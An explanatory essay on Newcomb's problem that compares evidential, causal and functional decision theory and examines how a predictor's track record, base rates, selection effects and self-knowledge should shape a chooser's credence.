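# Predictor Reliability in Decision Problems: How Much a Track Record Should Count When You Are Told the Prediction

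## Decision problems that contain a predictor

Decision theory studies how a person ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Most of its problems involve uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain or whether a horse will win. A small group also includes a predictor, someone or something that has forecast what the chooser will do and has usually set the payoffs based on that forecast. The predictor has a track record, a list of its past forecasts and what people then did. In some of these problems, the chooser also learns the forecast before she chooses.

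Newcomb's problem is the best known decision problem that contains a predictor. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised it. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and published the first paper on it in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

There are two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and you keep whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor with a good record predicted your choice. If it expected you to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside; if it expected you to take both, it left the opaque box empty. The predictor has since gone away, nothing you do now will change what the boxes contain, and you know all of this.

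| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Details vary between versions of the problem. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that Nozick's original had two opaque boxes and that he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, speaking only of "enormous confidence" in it. Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the million out if it predicts that you will decide by something like a coin toss.

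In both columns of the table, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Decision theorists call an act "dominant" when it does better in every possible state, and the case for two-boxing is that you should take a dominant act when you have one. The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. People who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, and you would rather be in the first group.

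The table is not enough to decide between these arguments, because its columns can be relabelled. Schmidtz and Wright redraw it with the headings "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. Neither choice is better in both columns, so neither dominates, although the problem itself has not changed. Anyone who relies on dominance must therefore explain why the first set of columns is the right one.

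Readers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since *Scientific American* ran it in July 1973. Nozick went through the letters for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the magazine's 1974 follow-up column. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen writers thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, four thought no such predictor could exist, and five proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers leaned the other way in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, where 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one.

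### Credence, conditional probability and screening off

Much of the disagreement is about evidence, and an everyday example can introduce the terms. Suppose you have kept notes on 100 mornings. The radio forecast rain on 40 of them, and it rained on 30 of those. It also rained on 6 of the other 60. Your neighbour listens to the same station but is forgetful. She carried her umbrella on 20 of the 40 mornings when the radio forecast rain, and on no other mornings. It rained on 15 of those 20 mornings.

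A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. If you wake up knowing nothing about today, your credence in rain should be about 0.36, since it rained on 36 mornings in the hundred. Then you see your neighbour go by with her umbrella. Your credence should now be the conditional probability of rain given the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines conditional probability in the standard way, as the probability of both things together divided by the probability of the thing you are conditioning on (which must not be zero). Here that is 0.15 divided by 0.20, or 0.75. Seeing the umbrella should therefore roughly double your credence in rain, even though the umbrella has no influence on the weather.

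Suppose instead that you heard the radio forecast rain before you looked out. Your credence in rain is already 30 out of 40, or 0.75. It stays at 0.75 whether your neighbour then appears with her umbrella (15 out of 20) or without it (also 15 out of 20). One fact screens off a second from a third when, once you know the first, learning the second gives you no more information about the third. Here the forecast screens off the umbrella from the rain. Your neighbour's record is as good as it was before, but her umbrella can't help you predict the weather once you have heard the forecast.

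### Three theories of choice

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on your doing it, where "expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which you choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor.

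Yudkowsky and Soares summarize each theory as a question. A follower of EDT asks which act would be the best news to hear about herself. A follower of CDT asks which act would bring about the best outcome. A follower of FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would bring about the best outcome.

**EDT.** Let the predictor be right with probability R, whichever choice people make. So among those who take one box, the predictor foresaw it for a share R, and the same goes for those who take both. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, defines a 90% reliable predictor in this way. The expected values are then:

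- One box: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0 = R × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R = 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. The two values are equal, at $500,500, when R is 0.5005, and EDT favours one box when R is higher than that. This assumes that every dollar up to the million is worth the same to you.

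The threshold is low because the prize is a thousand times the sure amount, so a predictor scarcely better than a coin is enough. The threshold rises as that ratio shrinks, though slowly. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that with a prize only ten times the sure amount, EDT still favours one box whenever R is above 0.55. Nozick presumed that at R = 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. At that reliability, the formula gives an expected $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing, and Neal, who is himself a two-boxer, thinks many people would take one box.

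The R in the calculation has to be your own credence that the prediction is correct, given your act and everything else you know. The predictor's accuracy on past choosers is a good substitute for that credence only if you know nothing else relevant. Neal explicitly makes this a condition for counting as a Newcomb problem.

**CDT.** A follower of CDT starts with her credence, p, that the million is already in the box. Her act has no effect on the contents, so she uses the same p for both options. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, and R doesn't enter the comparison. She takes both boxes whether the predictor is right 60% or 99% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this reasoning to a predictor that is certain to be correct, and concludes that the one-boxer would still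 have done better by taking both.

Nozick sided with the causal argument because of an example about a man who does not know which of two men, S or T, is his father. S died of a painful hereditary disease that strikes people in their mid-thirties, and the gene for it also gives people a bent for scholarship. T had neither. The son would somewhat prefer an academic life to professional baseball, but he reasons that going to graduate school would be a sign that S is his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The son's choice is evidence about who his father is but has no effect on it. The two-boxer argues that if the son is wrong to decide by conditional probabilities, so is the one-boxer.

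The two-boxer generally expects to go home with only $1,000, and one-boxers hold this against her. David Lewis (1981) took the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* from their taunt. He held that the million is either already there or not, and that you have no choice about which. Gallow's two-boxer character Chloe replies that the comparison is unfair because the one-boxer had more money in front of her to begin with. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes riches more seriously as a test of a theory, but still denies that they vindicate EDT, on the ground that its success in Newcomb problems does not generalize to other cases.

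**FDT.** Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the son in a story like Nozick's is reasoning badly. Their own example is an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. They think it would be silly to refuse to smoke in order to avoid the bad news, which is what EDT in its simple form recommends. But they deny that Newcomb's problem belongs with these cases, because a predictor, unlike a lesion, works out what you are going to decide.

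They compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, because both answers depend on the same sum, although neither calculator influences the other. Similarly, if the predictor has an accurate model of how you decide, its forecast and your act both depend on what your decision procedure yields for this problem. So a follower of FDT takes one box when the predictor is 99% accurate, because she considers only two scenarios: she takes one box, which is 99% likely to be full, or she takes both, and that same box is 99% likely to be empty.

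FDT and EDT recommend the same act in the standard problem, but for different reasons. EDT requires only that your act be correlated with the contents of the box. FDT also requires that the correlation come from the predictor tracking how you decide, so it matters how the predictor makes its forecasts. A predictor that used your height and place of birth could have a respectable record without containing anything much like the second calculator.

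### When both boxes are transparent

In a later version of the problem, you can see into both boxes. Neal traces a close relative of it to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In their 1978 version, the chooser opens the opaque box first, keeps whatever is inside, and only then decides whether to take the thousand. The payoffs stay the same, but because the predictor filled the box according to its forecast, seeing the contents in effect reveals the forecast. A note reading "I predicted that you would take one box" would also reveal the forecast.

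The rule for filling the box must be more precise, because your choice can now depend on what you see. Suppose someone is resolved to take both boxes if the million is there and only one if it is missing. As Neal observes, no forecast about her can be correct. Any forecast about someone with the opposite resolution will be correct. The usual fix is to have the predictor forecast only what you would do on seeing the million, and put the million in only if it predicts that you would take one box. A full box then means that the predictor expects you to leave the thousand behind. An empty box means that it expected you to take both had the box been full, and implies nothing about what it expects you to do when the box is empty.

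Seeing the money changes the evidence in the same way that hearing the radio did. While the box was opaque, the EDT calculation relied on your choice as evidence of its contents. Once you can see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about the contents, because the million is there whether you take one box or both. Neal reports that followers of both EDT and CDT widely favour taking both boxes at this point, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would still take one. Schmidtz and Wright would take one box if all they knew for sure was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000. If they could see inside, they say, those averages would no longer be relevant and they would take both.

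Yet a predictor that had been right about nine people in ten before you looked into the box still has that record afterwards. How should that record affect your choice once you know what it predicted about you?

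## Working out what a track record measures

A predictor that has been right about nine people in ten may be very good at telling people apart, or it may not be telling them apart at all. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, saw nothing puzzling about such a record when he first encountered Newcomb's problem. He thought almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast two boxes for everybody "and be about 90% accurate". He was wrong about how people choose, as he acknowledges, but if he had been right, that predictor would have reached 90% without distinguishing one person from another.

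### Three kinds of accuracy

Suppose that 1,000 people have faced the boxes without hearing the forecast, and that 900 of them took both boxes while 100 took one. Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 predictions that came true. Accuracy given the act is the share of people who took one box for whom the predictor had forecast one box. Accuracy given the prediction is the share of people forecast to take one box who then did so. The last two measures also apply to two-boxing, so a full score has five figures. Here they are for Stalnaker's lazy predictor and for a skilled one that correctly predicts 90% of the one-boxers and 90% of the two-boxers.

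| | Lazy predictor (always forecasts two boxes) | Skilled predictor (right about 90% of each group) |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 900 of 1,000 right (90%) | 900 of 1,000 right (90%) |
| People who took one box | 0 of 100 foreseen (0%) | 90 of 100 foreseen (90%) |
| People who took both boxes | 900 of 900 foreseen (100%) | 810 of 900 foreseen (90%) |
| Forecasts of one box | none | 90 of 180 right (50%) |
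| Forecasts of two boxes | 900 of 1,000 right (90%) | 810 of 820 right (99%) |

Both predictors are right 90% of the time. But the lazy predictor never fills a box, so its hundred one-boxers get nothing and everyone else gets $1,000. With the skilled predictor, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000.

The skilled predictor's one-box forecasts were right only 50% of the time, as the table shows. It forecast one box for 180 people, of whom 90 took one box and 90 took both. The predictor misjudges only a tenth of the two-boxers, but there are nine times as many of them as one-boxers, so its mistakes about them are as numerous as its correct one-box forecasts.

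This figure depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common each act is in the population. Of the 126 *Scientific American* readers in Gardner's column who picked a side, 89 chose one box and 37 chose both. Suppose they would act as they wrote. A predictor that is right about 90% of each group would forecast one box for about 84 of them, and about 80 of those forecasts would be correct, which is 96%. In the table, a predictor with the same skill is right in 50% of its one-box forecasts. When people divide evenly between the two acts, accuracy given the act and accuracy given the prediction are both 90%, which may be why they are so easy to confuse.

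EDT needs accuracy given the act, since it conditions on what you do. The two groups may have different figures, so write A₁ for the accuracy among one-boxers and A₂ for the accuracy among two-boxers. EDT then favours one box when

A₁ × $1,000,000 > (1 − A₂) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

that is, when A₁ + A₂ is more than 1.001. If both accuracies equal R, this is the old threshold of 0.5005. The skilled predictor has a sum of 1.8 and the lazy one a sum of exactly 1. A follower of EDT who has nothing else to go on should therefore take one box when facing the skilled predictor and both when facing the lazy one, although each is right 90% of the time.

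### Whether the problem is fully specified

Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's Many Problems*, argued that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution as people usually state it. On Neal's account, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that the overall probability of a correct prediction is close to 1. If many more people choose one way than the other, that probability doesn't settle how accurate the predictor is given each act, which a follower of EDT needs to know to calculate expected utilities. The lazy and skilled predictors are an example. Greater overall accuracy alone doesn't solve this problem. If only one person in 10,000 took one box, the lazy predictor would be right 99.99% of the time and still fill no boxes.

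Schmidtz and Wright credit Levi with a related observation about accuracy given the prediction. It is natural to read "right 90% of the time" as meaning that 90% of the people predicted to take one box then do so, and Levi proved that this does not entail that the predictor foresaw 90% of the one-boxers. A very cautious predictor illustrates the gap. Let it forecast one box for only ten of our 1,000 people and be right about nine of them. It forecasts two boxes for the remaining 990 and is right about 899. Whichever forecast it makes, it is right at least 90% of the time, yet it has foreseen only 9 of the 100 one-boxers. (EDT still favours one box here, narrowly in terms of the sum and comfortably in terms of money: one-boxers average $90,000 and two-boxers about $2,100.)

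Levi was right about the logic, but the indeterminacy arises only when one choice is much more common than the other. Suppose 500 people take one box and 500 take both, and the predictor makes 100 mistakes in all. Even if every mistake fell on a one-boxer, the predictor would still have foreseen 400 of those 500 choices, or 80%, and EDT would favour one box by a wide margin. Real people's choices seem closer to this even split than to Stalnaker's guess. So an overall figure of 90% is enough to determine what EDT recommends if you know that both choices are common, but not if you don't know how people chose.

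Nozick's wording leaves out the base rate. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), he describes a being that has often correctly predicted other people's choices in the same situation and has never, so far as you know, been wrong about you, but he doesn't break this record down by act. When he returned to the subject in Gardner's column, he was more careful and assumed, in a parenthesis, that whether the being predicts correctly is probabilistically independent of what you do. That amounts to assuming that A₁ and A₂ are equal.

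Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, go further than Levi and argue that the usual statement of the problem conflates two different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist, and give each a different way of constructing the joint probabilities of choice and prediction.

In Fearful's game, you set the probability that you take one box, and the predictor sets the probability of each forecast given each choice. You can't alter those second probabilities, which are the predictor's accuracy given the act. In Realist's game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and you set the probability of each choice given the forecast. Since you don't know the forecast, you must set the same probabilities whichever forecast the predictor has made, so your choice and the forecast are statistically independent.

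Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once, except in the trivial case where the player's choice is certain. The table shows why. One box was taken by 50% of the people the skilled predictor forecast to take one, and by about 1% of those it forecast to take two. Realist's game requires these two percentages to be equal. With the same totals, 18 of the 180 people forecast to take one box would have to do so, along with 82 of the other 820. The predictor would then have correctly forecast 18% of the one-boxers and 82% of the two-boxers. These add up to 100%, as they must whenever choice and forecast are independent, so a follower of EDT who believed she was in Realist's game would take both boxes too.

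Wolpert and Benford conclude from this that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, and that the stipulation of perfect prediction is "a red herring". They are right in one sense, because the two games conflict at almost any accuracy better than chance. But accuracy can still affect what you should do. In Fearful's game, you should take one box if the predictor is right 51% of the time and both if it is right 50.01% of the time.

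Neal replies to Levi and to Wolpert and Benford in a single footnote. He answers Levi that we may stipulate the predictor's accuracy given each act, and make it the same for both. This specifies the predictor's skill without specifying how many people one-box. He answers Wolpert and Benford that Realist's game removes the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer doesn't need that game, because she can accept that her choice is correlated with the forecast and deny only that it influences the forecast. This seems to me the better account of what two-boxers believe, since hardly any of them deny that the predictor is good.

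Equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers is easy to stipulate in a thought experiment but harder to achieve with a real predictor. Neal gives an example in which 80% of people belong to a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group where 55% do. The obvious method is to forecast the more common choice in each person's group. Out of 1,000 people, this correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%), for 87% overall. To make the two accuracies equal, the predictor must also forecast one box for about 14% of the first group, picked at random. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, but only about 37% of its one-box forecasts are correct. Always forecasting two boxes would be right 85% of the time in this population, so the equal-accuracy predictor Neal wants has a lower overall score than one that ignores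 the groups entirely. Ranking predictors by overall accuracy would therefore put these two in the wrong order for EDT's purposes.

### How much a run of successes supports

So far this report has treated the percentages as known exactly. In practice, a chooser must estimate them from past cases. In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an alien superintelligence called Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Everyone who took both boxes found the opaque one empty, and everyone who took only the opaque box found the million.

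Omega may still err sometimes, even if all 100 of its recorded predictions were correct. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of its accuracy. After s successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that accuracy stays the same throughout, and that you start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For Omega, it gives 101/102, or about 99%.

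An unbroken run of successes also limits how high Omega's error rate could plausibly be. If the error rate is e, the chance of 100 successes in a row is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 0.03. A predictor with a higher error rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. For long runs, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of successes.

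| Successes without a failure | Error rate by Laplace's rule | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 95% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These figures apply separately to Omega's accuracy with one-boxers and with two-boxers, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how many people chose each way. If 50 took one box and 50 took both, the limit on the error rate is about 6% for each group. If 99 took both and only one took one box, Omega's record with one-boxers is a single success, which is compatible with a very high error rate. If all 100 had taken both boxes, there would be no evidence about one-boxers, and the lazy predictor would have the same record as Omega. Laplace's rule would still give an accuracy of 1/2 for one-boxers, and the expected value of taking one box under EDT would be $500,000. But that 1/2 is only the assumption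 you started with, so it is a weak basis for a decision.

Some thought experiments give the predictor a far lower error rate, one in a trillion trillion. No feasible record could support that figure by itself. By the approximation above, you would need about three trillion trillion successes without a failure. If all eight billion people alive each made one choice every second and the predictor got every one right, collecting that many successes would take about 12 million years.

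To believe in such an error rate, you would need a theory of how the predictor works, and you could be no more confident in the rate than in the theory. Suppose you think there is one chance in a million that you have misunderstood the mechanism, and that in that case the predictor is no better than a coin. Your probability that it errs is then at least one in two million, however small the error rate is under the theory. Neal leaves perfect predictors out of his analysis partly because he finds it hard to see how a participant could be certain she was facing one, even if one were possible. This limit on confidence makes little difference in Newcomb's problem itself, since EDT's threshold is so low and CDT's recommendation doesn't depend on accuracy.

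### How the successes were collected

This arithmetic assumes that the cases on the list are a fair sample of the predictor's work. An old stock-tip fraud shows how misleading a record can be when they aren't. A swindler writes to 1,024 people about a share, telling half of them that it will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct tip, and again tells half that it will rise and half that it will fall. He repeats this with 256 people, then 128, and so on. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct tips in a row, and the swindler offers to sell her the eleventh.

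Every letter she holds is genuine and arrived before the event it predicted. The chance that the next tip is right is still only 50%, because the swindler knows nothing about shares. Laplace's rule would put it at 11/12, or about 92%.

Her letters are some evidence that her adviser is infallible. The swindler had one chance in 1,024 of sending ten correct tips to her in particular, whereas an infallible adviser would have been certain to. So the letters multiply the odds in favour of an infallible adviser by 1,024. But if she first thought such advisers were a million times rarer than swindlers, the odds should still be nearly a thousand to one that hers is a swindler.

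Someone who reads about her in the swindler's advertisement has weaker evidence than she does. The swindler was certain to end up with one customer like her, so her ten successes don't help the reader tell him from an infallible adviser. A chooser in Newcomb's problem is usually in the reader's position, because she sees other people's results and someone else has decided which ones to show her.

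The Monty Hall problem illustrates the same point. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) compares it with a variant called Monty Fall. A car is behind one of three doors, and you pick the middle one. In the original, the host knows where the car is and opens another door that hides a goat, say the left-hand one. The car is then behind the right-hand door with probability 2/3, so you should switch. In the variant, the host slips and accidentally knocks the left-hand door open, and there happens to be no car behind it. The car is then equally likely to be behind either of the remaining doors. You see the same open door in both cases, but what you should conclude depends on how it came to be open.

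The first question about a track record is whether it includes everyone who played. Suppose a predictor makes its predictions by tossing a coin, and a journalist collects results from volunteers. One-boxers who found an empty box are too embarrassed to come forward, and two-boxers who won $1,001,000 prefer to keep it private. The journalist hears only from one-boxers who won a million and two-boxers who won a thousand, so she honestly reports a perfect record. A predictor can also improve its score by turning people away. In Neal's two-group population, a predictor that refused to play with the second group could predict two-boxing for everyone else and be right 95% of the time.

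A track record can also overstate a predictor's accuracy if the predictor chose its method after seeing the choices. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a Newcomb problem for small stakes, after a long series of other games. As Neal recounts, they later found that a simple rule applied to people's earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks this is probably an overestimate, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they scored it on. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Ten two-way choices can come out in 1,024 ways, so an analyst who tries enough different rules on them will find one that fits all ten.

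A chooser also needs to know who vouches for the record. Shafir and Tversky told their participants that a program from MIT had been remarkably successful, with 92% of those who took only the second box finding the prize in it, against 17% of those who took both. This is a good way to report a record because it gives the accuracy for each choice, but the program did not exist. Neal's method for building a working predictor starts with a similar fraud. Before the predictor has any data, people have to believe it is already accurate, so that they choose as they would in a real Newcomb problem. He suggests bribing some people to pose as satisfied past participants. A later chooser should want to know whether the record still includes those false testimonials.

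If the record passes all these checks, the most useful thing to request is the number of people who took one box and the number who took both, with each group split by what the predictor had forecast. Those four numbers are enough to calculate every percentage in the first table. A chooser who expects to hear her own forecast also needs to know whether the people in the record heard theirs. The skilled predictor's 50% record on forecasts of one box comes from people who chose without knowing the forecast, and some of them might have chosen differently if they had known it.

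## Judging whether the record applies to you

Suppose you have those four numbers, and the predictor was right about 90% of the people who took one box and 90% of those who took both. These are rates for a population, and you are one person in it. Whether you should also be 90% confident that the predictor is right about you depends on what else you know.

Neal states this as a formal condition. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both acts, and let B stand for everything you know that could bear on whether it has predicted you correctly. Neal requires that

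Pr(correct | you take one box, and B) = Pr(correct | you take both, and B) = R.

B covers a great deal. It includes the rules of the problem, but also that you live in Paris, that you hated your decision theory course, and that you feel an initial pull towards one box but want to think some more. Once your act is given, none of this should move your credence away from R. (Neal tolerates a small movement, since no real person could meet the condition exactly.)

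In 1981 Ellery Eells distinguished "Type-A" beliefs, which concern a chooser picked at random, from "Type-B" beliefs, which concern the particular person who is deliberating. Only the Type-B beliefs matter for her decision. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, wrote in 2014 that anyone facing Newcomb's problem "has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him now" from everyone else who ever faces it. We can stipulate this in a thought experiment, but someone facing the problem in real life has to find out whether it is true of her.

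The condition is easier to believe when the predictor is very accurate. A predictor that is right about 90% of people could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and you may have some reason to think you belong to such a group. If it is right about 99.99% of people, such a group can contain at most one person in 10,000.

### A contestant who can work out the forecast

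In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) imagine a quiz show where an oracle called Cassandra interviews each contestant beforehand and predicts, with 99% accuracy, whether they will take one box or two. The first contestant, a single parent of three, takes one box and wins $1 million, while philosophy students in the audience scoff at her for leaving $1,000 behind. The second contestant is one of their classmates. When the host asks whether Cassandra knew she was a philosophy student, she says Cassandra asked about nothing else. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and goes home with $1,000.

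Viger and colleagues are one-boxers, and they tell the story to mock the student. Neal replies that she chose correctly, even by the standards of EDT. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, because she has just heard them scoff, and that Cassandra asked her about nothing else. She can therefore infer before she decides that the opaque box is empty, and taking only that box would not put money in it. The 99% record is genuine, but it gives her no reason to expect a million if she takes one box.

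Her inference depends on her assumption that Cassandra relied on that one answer. An oracle who asks a single question may also be watching how the contestant answers it. Viger and colleagues don't specify Cassandra's method, but they mention brain scans as one possibility.

Neal then changes the story so that the student can't make the inference. She has just started her course after a career in military intelligence, and she has never heard what her classmates think about Newcomb's problem. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of what such students do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she may think her background makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers, in which case the student has no reason to apply the 99% figure to herself.

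Viger and colleagues describe a more extreme case. A contestant falls ill just before airtime and a friend goes on in her place. Cassandra never interviewed the friend, so the contents of the box reflect a forecast about someone else. They agree that the friend should take both boxes. They also think everyone should take both boxes if Cassandra's past successes were lucky guesses. Their case for one-boxing requires that her success be no accident, so that her record is evidence that she can detect something in each contestant that leads to the eventual choice.

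### A predictor that sorts people into groups

Cassandra's method in the story is crude, but Neal thinks a realistic predictor could work similarly. It would sort people into groups by background or physical traits, find out how often people in each group take one box, and base its predictions on those rates. In the example from the last section, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do.

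Out of 1,000 people, the larger group contains 40 one-boxers and 760 two-boxers, and the smaller group contains 110 one-boxers and 90 two-boxers. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen share x of the larger group. It then foresees 110 + 40x of the 150 one-boxers and 760(1 − x) of the 850 two-boxers. The two accuracies are equal when

(110 + 40x) / 150 = 760(1 − x) / 850,

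which gives x = 0.139 and an accuracy of 0.770 for both kinds of chooser, the figures that the last section rounded. No other mix of forecasts does better while keeping the two accuracies equal.

Suppose you are in the larger group, and you know both your group and the predictor's method. The predictor forecast one box for a random 13.9% of your group, so your credence that the opaque box is full should be 0.139. This is true whether you take one box or both, because the random pick did not depend on anything about you. By EDT's formula, taking one box is worth $139,000 and taking both is worth $140,000. In the smaller group, you would know that the box is full, and taking both would again be worth $1,000 more.

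| What you know about your group | Chance of a full box if you take one | Chance of a full box if you take both | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.770 | 0.230 | One box |
| You are in the larger group | 0.139 | 0.139 | Both boxes |
| You are in the smaller group | 1 | 1 | Both boxes |

The first row shows where the predictor's apparent skill comes from. If you don't know your group, you start with a credence of 0.2 that you are in the smaller one. Taking one box should raise that credence to 110/150, or 0.73, and taking both should lower it to 90/850, or 0.11. Your act is evidence about the box only because it is evidence about your group. Once you know your group, the group screens off the forecast from your act, just as the radio forecast screened off the umbrella from the rain.

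Someone who sorts people by age or place of birth will therefore have trouble creating a real Newcomb problem, since people know their own age and birthplace. Neal suggests using traits that people can't observe in themselves, such as brain volume or gene variants. His condition then holds exactly, even if you know the size of each group, how often its members take one box and how the predictor treats it.

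### Knowing your group but not how it behaves

Most people would be in an intermediate position. They might know that they are over fifty and have taken a philosophy course, but have little idea how often such people take one box. Neal works out what they should believe by first treating every one-boxing rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely in each of two groups. They then learn that the predictor is right about 70% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers, and rule out every pair of rates that would make this impossible. If they then take one box, their choice is some evidence that people in their group tend to do so, and therefore that the predictor forecast one box for people like them.

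If the two groups are the same size, your credence that the predictor is right about you is 0.7. Otherwise, it depends on which group you are in.

| Sizes of the two groups | Credence if you are in the larger | Credence if you are in the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.704 | 0.620 |

These credences are the same whether you take one box or both, and they average 0.7 over the whole population. Accuracy is lower for the smaller group because the predictor can reach its overall score while being less accurate about a minority. But 0.62 is still far above EDT's threshold of 0.5005, so the lower accuracy doesn't change what EDT recommends.

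The results are less simple if you already have opinions about the groups. In one of Neal's examples, the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, and you are in the smaller one. Before you hear about the predictor's accuracy, you expect about 28% of the larger group and about 40% of your own to take one box. To be right about 70% of those who take one box and 70% of those who take both, the predictor has to treat the groups differently, and you will suspect that it mostly forecasts two boxes for the larger group and one box for yours. Your credence that it is right about you is then 0.769 if you take one box and only 0.287 if you take both, so you think the opaque box is probably full whatever you do. EDT still favours taking one box, with an expected payoff of about $769,000 against $714,000 for taking both. Using the 70% figure alone would give $700,000 against $301,000.

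People also know things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. Neal adds a private trait to the model, such as having read Nozick's paper, and makes the predictor's two groups equal in size. If 20% of people have the trait, someone with it should estimate the predictor's accuracy in her own case at about 0.56, and someone without it at about 0.73.

Neal considers private knowledge the greatest threat to his condition, including knowledge of how your deliberations are going. For example, you might think of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes and doubt that a predictor working from group statistics could have expected it. He suggests that the predictor keep its groups secret, or make them so narrow that traits rare in the population are common within a group.

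Neal proves that his condition holds if and only if your prior beliefs treat all the groups alike, because knowing your group is then useless to you. That is a strong assumption about anyone who has met other people and formed some idea of how they think. But the condition doesn't have to hold exactly for EDT to recommend one box. In these examples, ordinary ignorance leaves enough of the correlation in place, and only knowing both your group and how the predictor treats it removes the correlation completely.

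### Knowing your own inclination

Knowing something about your own decision can have the same effect as knowing your group. Suppose everyone lets a random device decide. Half of them set it to take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half set it to do so with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two halves apart and predicts each person's more likely choice will correctly predict 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers.

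If you have set your device to pick one box with probability 0.8, you know that the forecast was one box and that the million is there. The predictor still has an 80% chance of being right about you, as its record suggests. But whether it is right depends only on which option the device picks, so your act gives you no evidence about the contents. Nozick's rule against randomising would exclude this case, but Neal finds that rule as odd as penalising people who use logarithms while they deliberate.

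The tickle defence applies this reasoning to people who don't use random devices. The name comes from imagining that your little finger tickles if and only if the million is in the box. Once you notice whether it tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about the contents. In the case of the lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, the craving plays the role of the tickle. A woman who notices that she craves cigarettes already has the evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it, so EDT permits her to smoke.

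There may be no such sensation in Newcomb's problem, but Eells argued that a rational person always has a substitute, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Something about you, such as your character, is a common cause of the forecast and of your act. Eells assumes that it can influence your act only by giving you certain beliefs and desires. If you know what those are, learning whether the common cause is present would not help you predict your act. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so your act says nothing more about the common cause either, and hence nothing about the forecast. Your credence in a full box is then the same for both acts, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. (In Eells and Sober's *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, he and Elliott Sober later defended EDT without assuming that a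 common cause screens off its effects from each other.)

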